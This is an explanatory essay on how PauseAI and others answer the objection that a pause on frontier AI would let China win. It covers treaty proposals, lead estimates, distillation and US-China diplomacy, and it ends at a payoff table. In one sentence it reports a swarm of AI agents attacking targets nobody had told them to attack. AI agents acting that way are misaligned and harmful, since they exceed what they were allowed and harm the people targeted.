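# How AI pause advocates answer the objection that China will race ahead

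## The objection, and the answer PauseAI gives its volunteers

PauseAI is a volunteer campaign that asks governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems until developers know how to build them safely. Joep Meindertsma, who runs a Dutch software company, founded it in 2023, and that May the group announced its first protest, outside OpenAI. Its members fear that a company will build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of getting such a system to act on human values. PauseAI's *FAQ* cites AI researchers' estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome, such as human extinction, with a mean of about 14% and a median of 5%.

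The campaign has one international body, PauseAI Global, which manages the main website and social media accounts. According to PauseAI's organisation page, national groups set their own national strategy and typically have their own websites and legal entities. PauseAI US, which the biologist Holly Elmore founded, is a separate non-profit, largely unaffiliated with the global body.

The campaign wants governments to agree to a treaty pause, in which the United States, China and others together halt the largest training runs (the computations that produce a model from data), with checks and penalties. PauseAI (2024) set out the terms in a proposal dated 9 October 2024. All members of the United Nations would sign the treaty, which would create an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval before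 any training run above a certain size, for example a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and again before releasing the trained model.

The treaty would forbid training any model above a higher threshold unless someone could guarantee the model's safety. PauseAI sets that threshold at GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A general-purpose system crosses it if it has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train, or seems likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Narrow systems, such as software that reads medical images for signs of cancer, would be exempt. PauseAI accepts that alignment may prove unsolvable, which would make the ban permanent.

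The proposal still sets its limit at GPT-4, and current models are far more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the models of 2023 as too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone to much effect (Amodei, 2026). By the time he wrote this in September 2026, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had told them to attack. A treaty on PauseAI's 2024 terms would therefore forbid training runs of a kind that leading companies already carry out, as well as stopping the next generation of models. Every signatory would have to give up more than when PauseAI wrote the proposal.

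### The objection

The most common objection to a pause is that China would carry on and win. In its strongest form, the objection has three parts. First, if the United States stops alone, Chinese developers will keep training, catch up and pass it, and an authoritarian state will end up with the most powerful technology there is. Second, a government that expects AI to decide economic and military power will not agree to give up its chance at that power, least of all at a rival's request. Third, China would sign an agreement and then train in secret, and it would gain the most from doing so once everyone else had stopped.

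The objection works against a treaty only when its claims are combined. On its own, the claim about the lead counts only against a one-sided pause, so someone who wants a treaty can accept it. But if China openly stayed out or secretly cheated, the treaty would become a one-sided pause, and the side that paused would lose its lead.

Amodei has publicly argued much of this case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gave was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Six days later, he wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that he would support "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", as quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026).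 He called the chances of such a pause "very low", particularly the chances of keeping it in place for an extended period, but added that "we should try". He estimated that a global pause could give researchers at least another year or two to work on safety, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

Amodei and PauseAI largely agree about a one-sided pause. They disagree about whether China would join a deal and whether the deal would last. Amodei also worries about verification. His September essay put coordination with authoritarian governments last of three steps and stressed how hard it would be to check that they complied. Anthropic had taken a similar position in June. According to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), a real pause would need major AI companies in several countries,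 above all the US and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. Anthropic has a stake in the debate because it sells frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

Some people accept that America cannot stop alone but question how dangerous a Chinese lead would be. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agreed with Amodei that the United States "cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues". But he found the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination.

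### The FAQ entry, sentence by sentence

PauseAI's standard reply is the FAQ entry "If we Pause, what about China?" It has seven sentences in two paragraphs, and the only date in it is September 2023.

PauseAI opens by saying that China "has stricter AI regulations than virtually any other country". It adds that, until September 2023, China did not allow chatbots and did not allow developers to train on internet data. PauseAI does not say what follows from this. It could mean that China is less certain to win the race, because it holds back its own developers, or that its government might accept more restrictions, because it already restricts AI.

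In the third sentence, PauseAI argues that China's government is more controlling than others and so has more reason to fear a technology whose effects nobody can control or predict. This answers the claim about refusal, and Amodei uses a version of the same premise. In his December post he expected China to slow itself down "a bit" because AI is "a mundane political threat to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. But he concluded only that there would be some self-restraint alongside American export controls, with no treaty to halt development.

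As further evidence that China might not refuse to pause, PauseAI writes that China was the only country to mention the possibility of a pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI safety.

PauseAI doesn't specify what kind of pause it means until the fifth sentence: "we are primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty". In the sixth, it adds that China must sign too. This answers the concern about the lead by rejecting the assumption behind it, because if China stops as well, nobody is left to race ahead. The word "primarily" leaves room for other requests, and the proposal also urges individual countries, especially the United States, to start now.

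PauseAI ends its answer by arguing that China should also want the treaty if it guarantees that other nations will stop and has "sufficient enforcement mechanisms". This is a further argument against refusal, based on self-interest, because a country that fears losing the race gains when its rivals drop out. The answer addresses cheating only here, and PauseAI assumes that enforcement will be sufficient. Its proposal covers methods for catching cheats, from chip tracking to data centre inspections.

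So most of the entry is about whether China would agree to a pause, with almost nothing on whether it would keep its word. PauseAI does not dispute in these seven sentences that a lead in AI would be worth having. It also leaves out a route to a pause that would not depend on China's signature. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* names two ways to reach an international pause, a treaty and a halt somewhere in the chip supply chain. That halt could happen at Nvidia, which designs nearly all the chips for training runs, at TSMC, which makes them, or at ASML, which builds the machines TSMC uses.

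### How the answer reaches volunteers

PauseAI directs new volunteers to its FAQ early. When someone signs up, an automated message alerts the onboarding team, and a member invites the recruit to a one-to-one call and suggests joining or starting a local group, or joining one of the international teams. The FAQ comes first on the list of basic reading, followed by the proposal and pages on the risks, on urgency and on how a pause could go wrong. Volunteers who want more can also use a page of counterarguments, a guide to lobbying in the United States and a tool for writing emails.

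In a playbook for anyone who represents the campaign, PauseAI lists the minimum they must be able to explain to any audience, "from a journalist to a neighbour". The opening messages are that AI is already powerful and improving fast, that there may be less than a decade left to act, and that nobody knows how to make it safe. PauseAI tells speakers to begin with what people can already see, such as AI that writes emails or replaces customer service staff, and to support their timelines with the AI companies' own forecasts.

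A companion document, PauseAI's *Core Positions*, lists ten claims that every chapter must adopt. None of them mentions China or a treaty. The closest is the tenth, that society as a whole, including international bodies, should choose openly and knowingly what happens with AI. A chapter can therefore adopt all ten without having an agreed answer to the objection. Another of the claims, that alignment will very likely not be solved within the next decade, makes the objection harder to answer, because PauseAI's proposal keeps the ban in force until alignment is solved. If that is right, China would have to keep to the treaty for ten years or more, and Amodei doubts that even a pause of a year or two would last.

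PauseAI's *Flyering Guide* gives volunteers a few lines to use when a passerby asks what the flyers are about. One of them is "A global treaty/moratorium on the largest general-purpose AI training runs", and the word "global" is the closest the guide comes to addressing the objection about China. The guide advises volunteers to inform rather than persuade, to move on when a conversation turns unpleasant, and to prepare answers to likely questions, but it leaves them to work out those answers themselves.

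Volunteers who lobby get fuller preparation. In 2026 PauseAI US held PauseCon, a conference in Washington with a lobbying workshop and a protest in front of the Capitol. At least sixty participants also had meetings with congressional staff. The main request was that members of Congress support a global treaty to halt frontier AI development. The case for the treaty was that China does not want to lose control of AI either and has said so publicly, that bitter enemies cooperated during the Cold War, that verification is possible because so few companies make the chips, and that support for a ban is widespread. Unlike the FAQ entry, this case gives a reason to think that cheating could be caught.

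Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, told the conference that a congressional staffer known for rudeness had asked him whether he was one of the idiots who wanted China to win. Leahy replied that a one-sided pause would obviously be dumb and that the situation called for negotiation, as in the Cold War. By Leahy's account, the staffer was taken aback. This is a single anecdote from an interested party, but Leahy rejected a one-sided pause immediately, while a volunteer who recites PauseAI's FAQ entry says four sentences about China before reaching that point.

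Felix De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, goes further than either. In an account of his early meetings with 16 congressional offices, he wrote that he spends much of his time arguing that superintelligence is a "doomsday device" that could end the world whoever builds it, rather than a weapon for the country that builds it first. If he is right, winning the race is worth nothing, and the claim about the lead fails even if China refuses to sign. But the argument persuades only listeners who believe humans could lose control of such a system, and De Simone found that many offices had never heard of that risk. He then argues that a treaty is feasible, citing the precedent of nuclear non-proliferation agreements and the technical means of detecting large training runs.

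PauseAI US's *Gov't Action Kit* (2024) is a plan, with a budget of about $50,000, to mail books, a letter and a T-shirt to some 600 federal politicians and state governors, and to send 200 more kits to news outlets. It has no script for volunteers and no answer to the objection about China. In it, PauseAI US admits that the campaign's message is "a tough, tough sell" and that meetings with dozens of politicians had yet to produce a law.

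### "Every Debate On Pausing AI"

In March 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports negotiating a pause, published *Every Debate On Pausing AI* on Astral Codex Ten, a satirical dialogue about how these conversations go wrong. A Supporter proposes that America negotiate a pause with China, transparent and enforceable on both sides. The Opponent answers that a unilateral pause would let China destroy America. The Supporter keeps explaining the proposal, and the Opponent keeps rewording the same answer until the dialogue ends.

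In between, the Supporter guesses at what the real worry might be and answers each guess, but the Opponent doesn't respond to any of the answers. In case the worry is that China would not agree, the Supporter says that scientists from the two countries have held fairly successful low-level talks, and that China has more reason than America to want a pause because it is behind. Even if Beijing refuses now, the Supporter adds, the two sides could prepare a framework to use after a warning shot, an accident serious enough to frighten both governments. In case the worry is that China would break its word, the Supporter says each country could monitor the other's data centres, less intrusively than inspectors have monitored nuclear sites. In case it is about lost benefits, the Supporter says the two governments could agree in advance on red lines that would start the pause and green lines that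 would end it, and people could go on using existing chatbots throughout.

Finally the Supporter protests that "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" and quotes three sources. One is the treaty sentence from PauseAI's FAQ. Another is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a pause, who writes that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. The third is David Krueger, keynote speaker at a recent round of protests, who describes company leaders agreeing to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world.

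The dialogue is limited as evidence because a supporter wrote both parts. The Opponent is a foolish character who never argues about anything but the lead, so the Supporter has to raise the better arguments, refusal and cheating. Leahy's rude staffer fits this caricature fairly well, but Amodei does not, since he rejected a one-sided pause and endorsed a verifiable global one in the same sentence.

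The claim that almost nobody wants America to go first is also slightly overstated. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommended pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then trying very hard to negotiate a deal. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed set on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Because this pause would start before China had agreed to anything, it is fair to call it unilateral.

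### The marches of November 2026

At its events that November, the campaign put the international demand first. On 1 November about 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin, the day before the German government's digital summit. According to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), they wanted Germany to join other EU members and partners such as Britain in starting negotiations for an international AI agreement. The German group then had 15 local branches, and 153 professors had backed its appeal for an agreement.

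The French group Pause IA and another campaign, Stop The AI Race, took the demand to both governments by calling a march in Paris for 14 November, two weeks later, from the American embassy to the Chinese one. Boero's (2026) preview for the technology site Clubic, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, described it as a demand for an international treaty. The organisers chose the Saturday before Donald Trump was due in China, on 18 November, for a summit of Pacific economies where he was to meet Xi Jinping. Their notice in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, announced marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington on the same day. 24.ae's *مظاهرات مناهضة للذكاء الاصطناعي*, a page of photographs from around that date, describes demonstrations in several European and American cities, where protesters also wanted limits on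 new data centres.

The Paris protest started near the Place de la Concorde at 11 a.m., followed the Seine to the Alma bridge and stopped for a rally near the Chinese embassy on Avenue George V. It then continued to the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. The organisers asked Trump and Xi to conclude an agreement to stop the AI arms race.

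## What would happen if only the United States stopped

PauseAI's proposal says that individual countries "can and should" pause right now, especially the United States, or California specifically, because virtually all the leading AI companies are there. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* argues that a ban in the United States alone, or even in California alone, would halt the development of cutting-edge models, because China and everyone else "seem pretty far behind" and could join a treaty somewhat later. PauseAI also expects the first government that acts to push the others, because a government that sees AI built abroad as a danger to its own people has a national security reason to stop other countries from building it.

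PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* says that if one country pauses, the others will continue, and a "non-cooperative actor" might be the first to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at essentially every intellectual task). PauseAI calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. It includes a national pause that lets worse actors reach AGI first in its list of political compromises that might be worse than no pause. In *Building the Pause Button*, PauseAI does not expect any single country to manage a pause, because the economic incentives are too strong and the country would put itself at a geopolitical disadvantage.

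Some of these positions are compatible. A country can have a duty to stop even if nobody expects it to. When someone quoted the "can and should" sentence to Holly Elmore of PauseAI US in 2025, she took it to mean that every actor ought to stop advancing dangerous capabilities, whether or not the others do. Advocates can also consistently ask America for a short pause while doubting that it would accept a long one, and the proposal concedes that no country will risk its competitive advantage for long if its rivals don't stop.

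The feasibility page is harder to reconcile with the warning about national pauses. PauseAI tells people not to worry if China joins late, but also that a national pause might be worse than nothing. Both can be right only if China signs before it catches up, and PauseAI wants a pause of indefinite length. "Pretty far behind" may have been a fair description of China when PauseAI wrote the feasibility page, probably in 2024, since the page describes a 2005 United Nations declaration as almost 20 years old. But to hold both positions, PauseAI has to say how late China could join. That depends on the size of the American lead, for which PauseAI gives no figure.

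### Three views of slowing down alone

Elmore's remark comes from a thread on the EA Forum, an online forum about effective altruism. Sharpe (2025) had argued in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* that people could choose not to build AGI. He thought an immediate pause was neither feasible nor quite warranted, and cited Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk for many years. Elmore objected that "Pause NOW" was the strongest and clearest message, and that campaigners who call a pause unrealistic help make it unrealistic. Shulman then added the argument he considered his most important, which Sharpe had left out.

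Shulman argued that the closer the race is when AI becomes really powerful, the less slack the leading country has, meaning time for work such as alignment without losing its lead. If the United States slows down without an agreement strong enough to last, its lead shrinks and it is less able to pause later, "when it counts". The American and Chinese governments could each stop their own companies from recklessly building something that might overthrow them, but a government with a foreign rival close behind would need to be far more convinced of the danger before it did so.

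Shulman compared a US-only pause to one-sided nuclear disarmament. He favours treaties that reduce arsenals, but would oppose NATO destroying all its weapons at once and then facing extortion from Russia and China. A one-sided cut that still leaves a deterrent can be a good gesture, but he thought giving up the AI lead would be a much bigger sacrifice. He also asked campaigners to consider what happens if they fail, because a step that makes a global deal only slightly more likely is not worth taking if it leaves the world much worse off without one.

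A commenter called Larks described three ways Shulman could be wrong. The country that carries on might gain so large a lead that it has more slack than anyone had before. It might also pause, feeling less need to hurry. Or it might slow down because it had been following the leader, copying its models and smuggling its chips. Shulman thought the first two were possible but less likely. He saw some truth in the third, but expected the gap to close anyway and most of the slowing to come early, when it matters less.

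Larks also suggested imagining how good it would be if China credibly paused alone, and then asking how many of the benefits would apply to an American pause. But the two cases are not equivalent, because China is behind. A Chinese pause would widen the American lead and give the United States more slack, while an American pause would first use up the existing lead.

Elmore holds the view behind Larks's third scenario. Speaking for herself rather than her organisation, she wrote that a one-sided pause would make the world safer than no pause, because it would slow development worldwide. Without American frontier research to imitate, other countries would take longer to reach the same insights.

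Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, doubted that the race is a coordination problem of this kind. He argued that an AI that destroys the world also kills the people who built it, so no company can keep the benefits and leave the risk to others. If companies race anyway, in his view, it is because they disagree about how large the risk is. If he is right and the same holds for governments, a government that came to believe in the danger would stop regardless of what its rival did. But the argument is weaker for states than for the companies Barnett was writing about, because the leading state would gain military power over the other.

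Amodei takes a position between Shulman's and Elmore's. In the second step of his September plan, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The steps need not come in order, so this one could start before China had agreed to anything. He wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. That can be true only if the slowdown delays the United States by less time than its lead, or if China slows down as well. He also said that companies would keep training models rather than halt, but would take the time to make them safe and let outside evaluators confirm it.

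A larger lead would allow a longer slowdown. Anthropic has argued that democracies hold a substantial lead in the computing power used to train and run AI, and that they mainly need to avoid squandering it. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

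### How far behind China is

Most estimates of the gap compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies offer only as a service. These estimates are a rough guide to China's position because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days between the first time a public closed model matched its score on a combined index of benchmarks and the day the open-weight model became available to download. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when it was released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at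 release, and DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, was 130. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so China leads in open-weight models by about three months.

Other measures put the gap somewhat higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. That gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap on the same index at 5 points as of 1 September. Mozilla also estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, using data on how long a task models can complete.

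The gap is wider on some skills and on tests that developers can't see in advance. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from the spring of 2026, put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the real difference.

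Published estimates of the American lead this year range from about two to ten months. The lead may be longer because, as Raschka notes, American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, though Chinese companies may be holding models back too. On these estimates, the lead alone is too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

### How much Chinese developers copy

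If Chinese developers depend heavily on American work, they would slow down once that work stopped, as Elmore expects, but if they could make the same progress without it, they would soon catch up and take the lead, and Shulman's worry would be justified. The best evidence on this concerns distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. In February 2026,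 researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then training a smaller model on those plans to organise such work.

Sources disagree about how much of China's overall progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and the documents don't resolve the disagreement. They show that distillation is common, but the projects Reuters describes mostly improve smaller models, and distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.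 The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies, which is similar to Elmore's point about rivals.

China also copies in ways other than distillation. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), Scott Alexander described China's strategy as "fast follow". By his account, China accepts that it will trail for about ten years while it builds its own chip industry, and counts on smuggled chips and stolen advances to keep the gap at one or two years instead of four or five. However, Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models.

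Suppose the American lead is four months and the United States stops for a year. If Chinese developers can keep up their pace without copying American models, they catch up after four months and end the year eight months ahead. If they move at half speed once they have nothing left to copy, they still catch up after four months, because they can learn from the existing American models, but they make only four months' worth of progress in the remaining eight. Without a pause, the Americans would have made twelve months' worth of progress over the year.

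In both cases the world's most advanced AI arrives later than it would have and America loses its lead, so Elmore can be right about the speed of development while Shulman is right about the gap. Heavy copying means the pause slows the world down more and leaves America less far behind when it ends, but it doesn't preserve the lead. People who mainly fear that no one can control the technology may accept losing the lead in exchange for slower development, but those who mainly fear a Chinese victory will not. Neither will Shulman, who expects a tight race later on, when the models are more dangerous.

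### What smaller delays cost

Much of the public argument about losing to China concerns measures far milder than a pause. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated the cost of the safety bills then under discussion, which would make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimated that the testing would cost about $25 million, while training a model such as GPT-6 might cost $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the total closer to 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for the next round of demands, which would require outside audits and chips that report their location. If America could train a model ten times the size of China's best without these rules, it could still train one about 9.8 times the size with them.

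That estimate does not cover a pause. A rule that adds 2% to the cost of a training run still lets the run go ahead, but a pause cancels it, and America loses more of its lead with every month the pause lasts. Alexander set a full pause aside because most people who discuss one want it to be mutual. He equated a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, which suggests that a one-sided pause of that length would use up the lead. America would still have its chips when the pause ended, which would help it recover, but PauseAI also wants to pause relevant improvements in hardware.

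In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Lifland writes for, modelled the effect of this delay in December, and their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

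A six-week pause at one company therefore delays the frontier by about a twentieth of that time. The same fraction does not apply to a national pause. Anthropic's American competitors are carrying on, and some are close enough to reach the same capabilities at nearly the same time. A national pause would stop all of them, and the nearest developers still working would be in China, months behind. The frontier would be delayed by at least the length of their lag, provided the pause lasted that long.

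The estimate does show how little a developer may achieve by delaying on its own when others can take its place. Anthropic has also continued its smaller-scale research. PauseAI wants a pause to cover relevant improvements in algorithms as well, and suggests limiting the publication of new training methods. But it concedes that this would be harder to enforce than limits on computing power, because hardware is easier to trace than software. If American researchers kept finding and publishing better training methods during a national pause, Chinese developers could use them in the large training runs that American companies had given up.

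## Whether China would agree to a treaty

The American lead is too short to last through a long one-sided pause, so PauseAI's answer depends on China signing a treaty. As evidence that China might sign, the FAQ entry cites the facts that China regulates AI strictly, restricted chatbots and training data until September 2023, and raised the idea of a pause at the UN Security Council, though only the last is about stopping AI development.

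### What China said at the Security Council

The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. According to the verbatim record, *9381st meeting* (2023), China's representative, Zhang Jun, called for testing AI throughout its life cycle so that "humankind has the ability to press the pause button at critical moments". No other speaker used the word "pause", so the FAQ is right in a narrow sense. But Zhang wanted people to be able to stop AI in an emergency, and didn't propose that anyone stop developing it. PauseAI's paraphrase, "the possibility of implementing a pause", is therefore a generous reading of his remark.

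The rest of the speech is mixed. Zhang told leading technology companies to avoid developing technologies that may have serious negative consequences, which is at least a call for restraint. He also wanted each country to govern AI according to its own conditions and stage of development, which fits badly with a single worldwide limit on training runs. He accused certain developed countries of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technology.

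Mozambique came closer to PauseAI's position than China did. Its deputy foreign minister said it would be crucial to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor the use of AI if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Council, as his personal view, that AI carried a risk of human extinction and that a solution for superintelligence might take decades to find. Russia opposed any supranational body to oversee AI, which PauseAI's treaty would require. Judging by these statements, Russia was a clearer obstacle to the treaty than China.

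### How strict the Chinese rules were

The claim about chatbots is partly right. China's first rules specifically for generative AI, the Interim Measures of July 2023, took effect on 15 August. Baidu, the Chinese search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March but opened it to the public only on 31 August, after the government approved it. Ordinary people in China therefore had to wait until about September for a Chinese rival to ChatGPT, but companies were free to build and test one in the meantime.

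The claim about internet data looks wrong. Chinese companies had already trained large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. The Interim Measures require developers to use data from lawful sources, which restricts training but doesn't ban it. They also exempt research and development that doesn't lead to a public service.

That exemption limits what the FAQ's first claim can show. A rule about public services doesn't restrain a company that trains a more powerful model in private, though China may well be stricter than almost anyone about what a chatbot can tell the public. Beijing has also relaxed its approach when it felt behind. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) reports that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, China gave priority to economic stimulus and "regulatory flexibility" so that its companies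 could catch up, though PauseAI cites the same period as an example of strictness.

Chinese regulation is better evidence that Beijing could comply with a treaty than that it would want one. If the government can hold back the release of a chatbot by one of its largest companies, it could probably also order that company to stop a training run.

### How Beijing responded to calls for a slowdown

In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (19 November 2026), Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, studied China's reaction to Amodei's September essay. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering". The Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, described it as a "Cold War script" with provisions for containing China hidden inside an appeal for safety.

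Amodei had given them grounds for the second complaint by asking for tighter export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, both to preserve the American lead, and by naming the Chinese Communist Party as the main rival. Editorials in the Global Times and China Daily presented this as a plan to hold Chinese companies back, then use the lead to build a global safety regime without China. They also accused American companies of smearing China to justify their own spending and keep out domestic competitors.

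Very little of this was about whether AI should slow down. Sheehan and Zhuang argue that when a proposal comes with an attack on the Party, the Party will always respond to the attack. The timing supports their argument. In June and July, Anthropic executives, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require a deliberate slowdown. Chinese media covered these statements, but Chinese officials did not reply until Amodei's essay in September. Their earlier silence doesn't show that Beijing agreed with the statements, since it may have seen no need to answer.

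Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism rather than the outright rejection others had seen. Some Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Those who doubted feasibility might change their minds if shown a workable system of checks. In private conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing down as one possible response. But these people are unnamed, and Sheehan and Zhuang write that the wider community "is in no way embracing pacing".

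Other Chinese doubts about AI are less useful to PauseAI. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes a growing group of sceptics in the media, policy circles and academia who worry about jobs, social effects, safety, wasted money and AI failing to deliver the expected growth. People who think AI is overhyped have less reason to race for it, but they also have less reason to accept inspections to stop it.

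China's reaction is a problem for PauseAI's other route to a pause, halting the chip supply chain. If the United States and its allies cut off chips to China alone, Beijing would see this as the containment it already complains about, and the treaty would become harder to get.

### What the two governments have agreed

China has made its own proposals for governing AI internationally. At the 2023 Security Council meeting, Zhang cited a government paper from that February offering to promote an international mechanism open to every country. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025. These proposals emphasised human control, a role for the UN and equal access for developing countries, but did not include a ceiling on training runs. Sheehan argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*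 (2024) that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but was still linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed after the September summit in Washington to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

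On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and each could warn the other quickly about a serious incident. The dialogue included no commitment to slow development, as ChinaTechNews.com noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

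The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, five days after the marchers in Paris had called on them to end the AI arms race. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal guardrails. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, as the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *Trump* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

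Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed "SI", short for super intelligence. The White House uses the term for AI in general, and said in September that both leaders had agreed to use it, so Trump may not have meant the kind of AI that concerns PauseAI.

None of this brings a pause much closer, but it does support a point PauseAI US gave its lobbyists, that China has said publicly it doesn't want to lose control of AI. Of the two leaders, Trump has been more openly opposed to limits. Before the September summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting he said he opposed strong regulation to control and suppress the technology and would not allow such regulation, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders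 Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days earlier his government had announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

Neither the United States nor China has so far offered to sign a treaty, though people who raise the objection about China usually assume that the United States would sign and China would refuse. Xi's statements commit him to very little, and he gives up nothing by sounding cooperative while Trump is refusing.

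### Whether a treaty would be in China's interest

The last argument in PauseAI's FAQ entry is that China should want a treaty that binds everyone. This argument doesn't depend on what Chinese leaders have said. A simple game with invented numbers shows when that reasoning works.

Two countries each choose whether to race or pause. A country gains 10 if it wins the race and loses 10 if the other country wins. If both pause, each gets 0. The chance of a catastrophe is q whether one country races or both do, and in a catastrophe each country loses 100. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to win, so each gets 0 on average.

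Suppose the two countries have agreed to pause and one of them is considering breaking the agreement. If q is the probability that breaking it would lead to catastrophe, the country would gain 10 if it avoided catastrophe and lose 100 if it didn't, for an average of 10(1−q) − 100q. That is above zero only if q is below about 9%. The table gives one country's average result at two levels of risk.

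| This country | The other country | Result if q = 5% | Result if q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| races | pauses | 4.5 | −12 |
| pauses | pauses | 0 | 0 |
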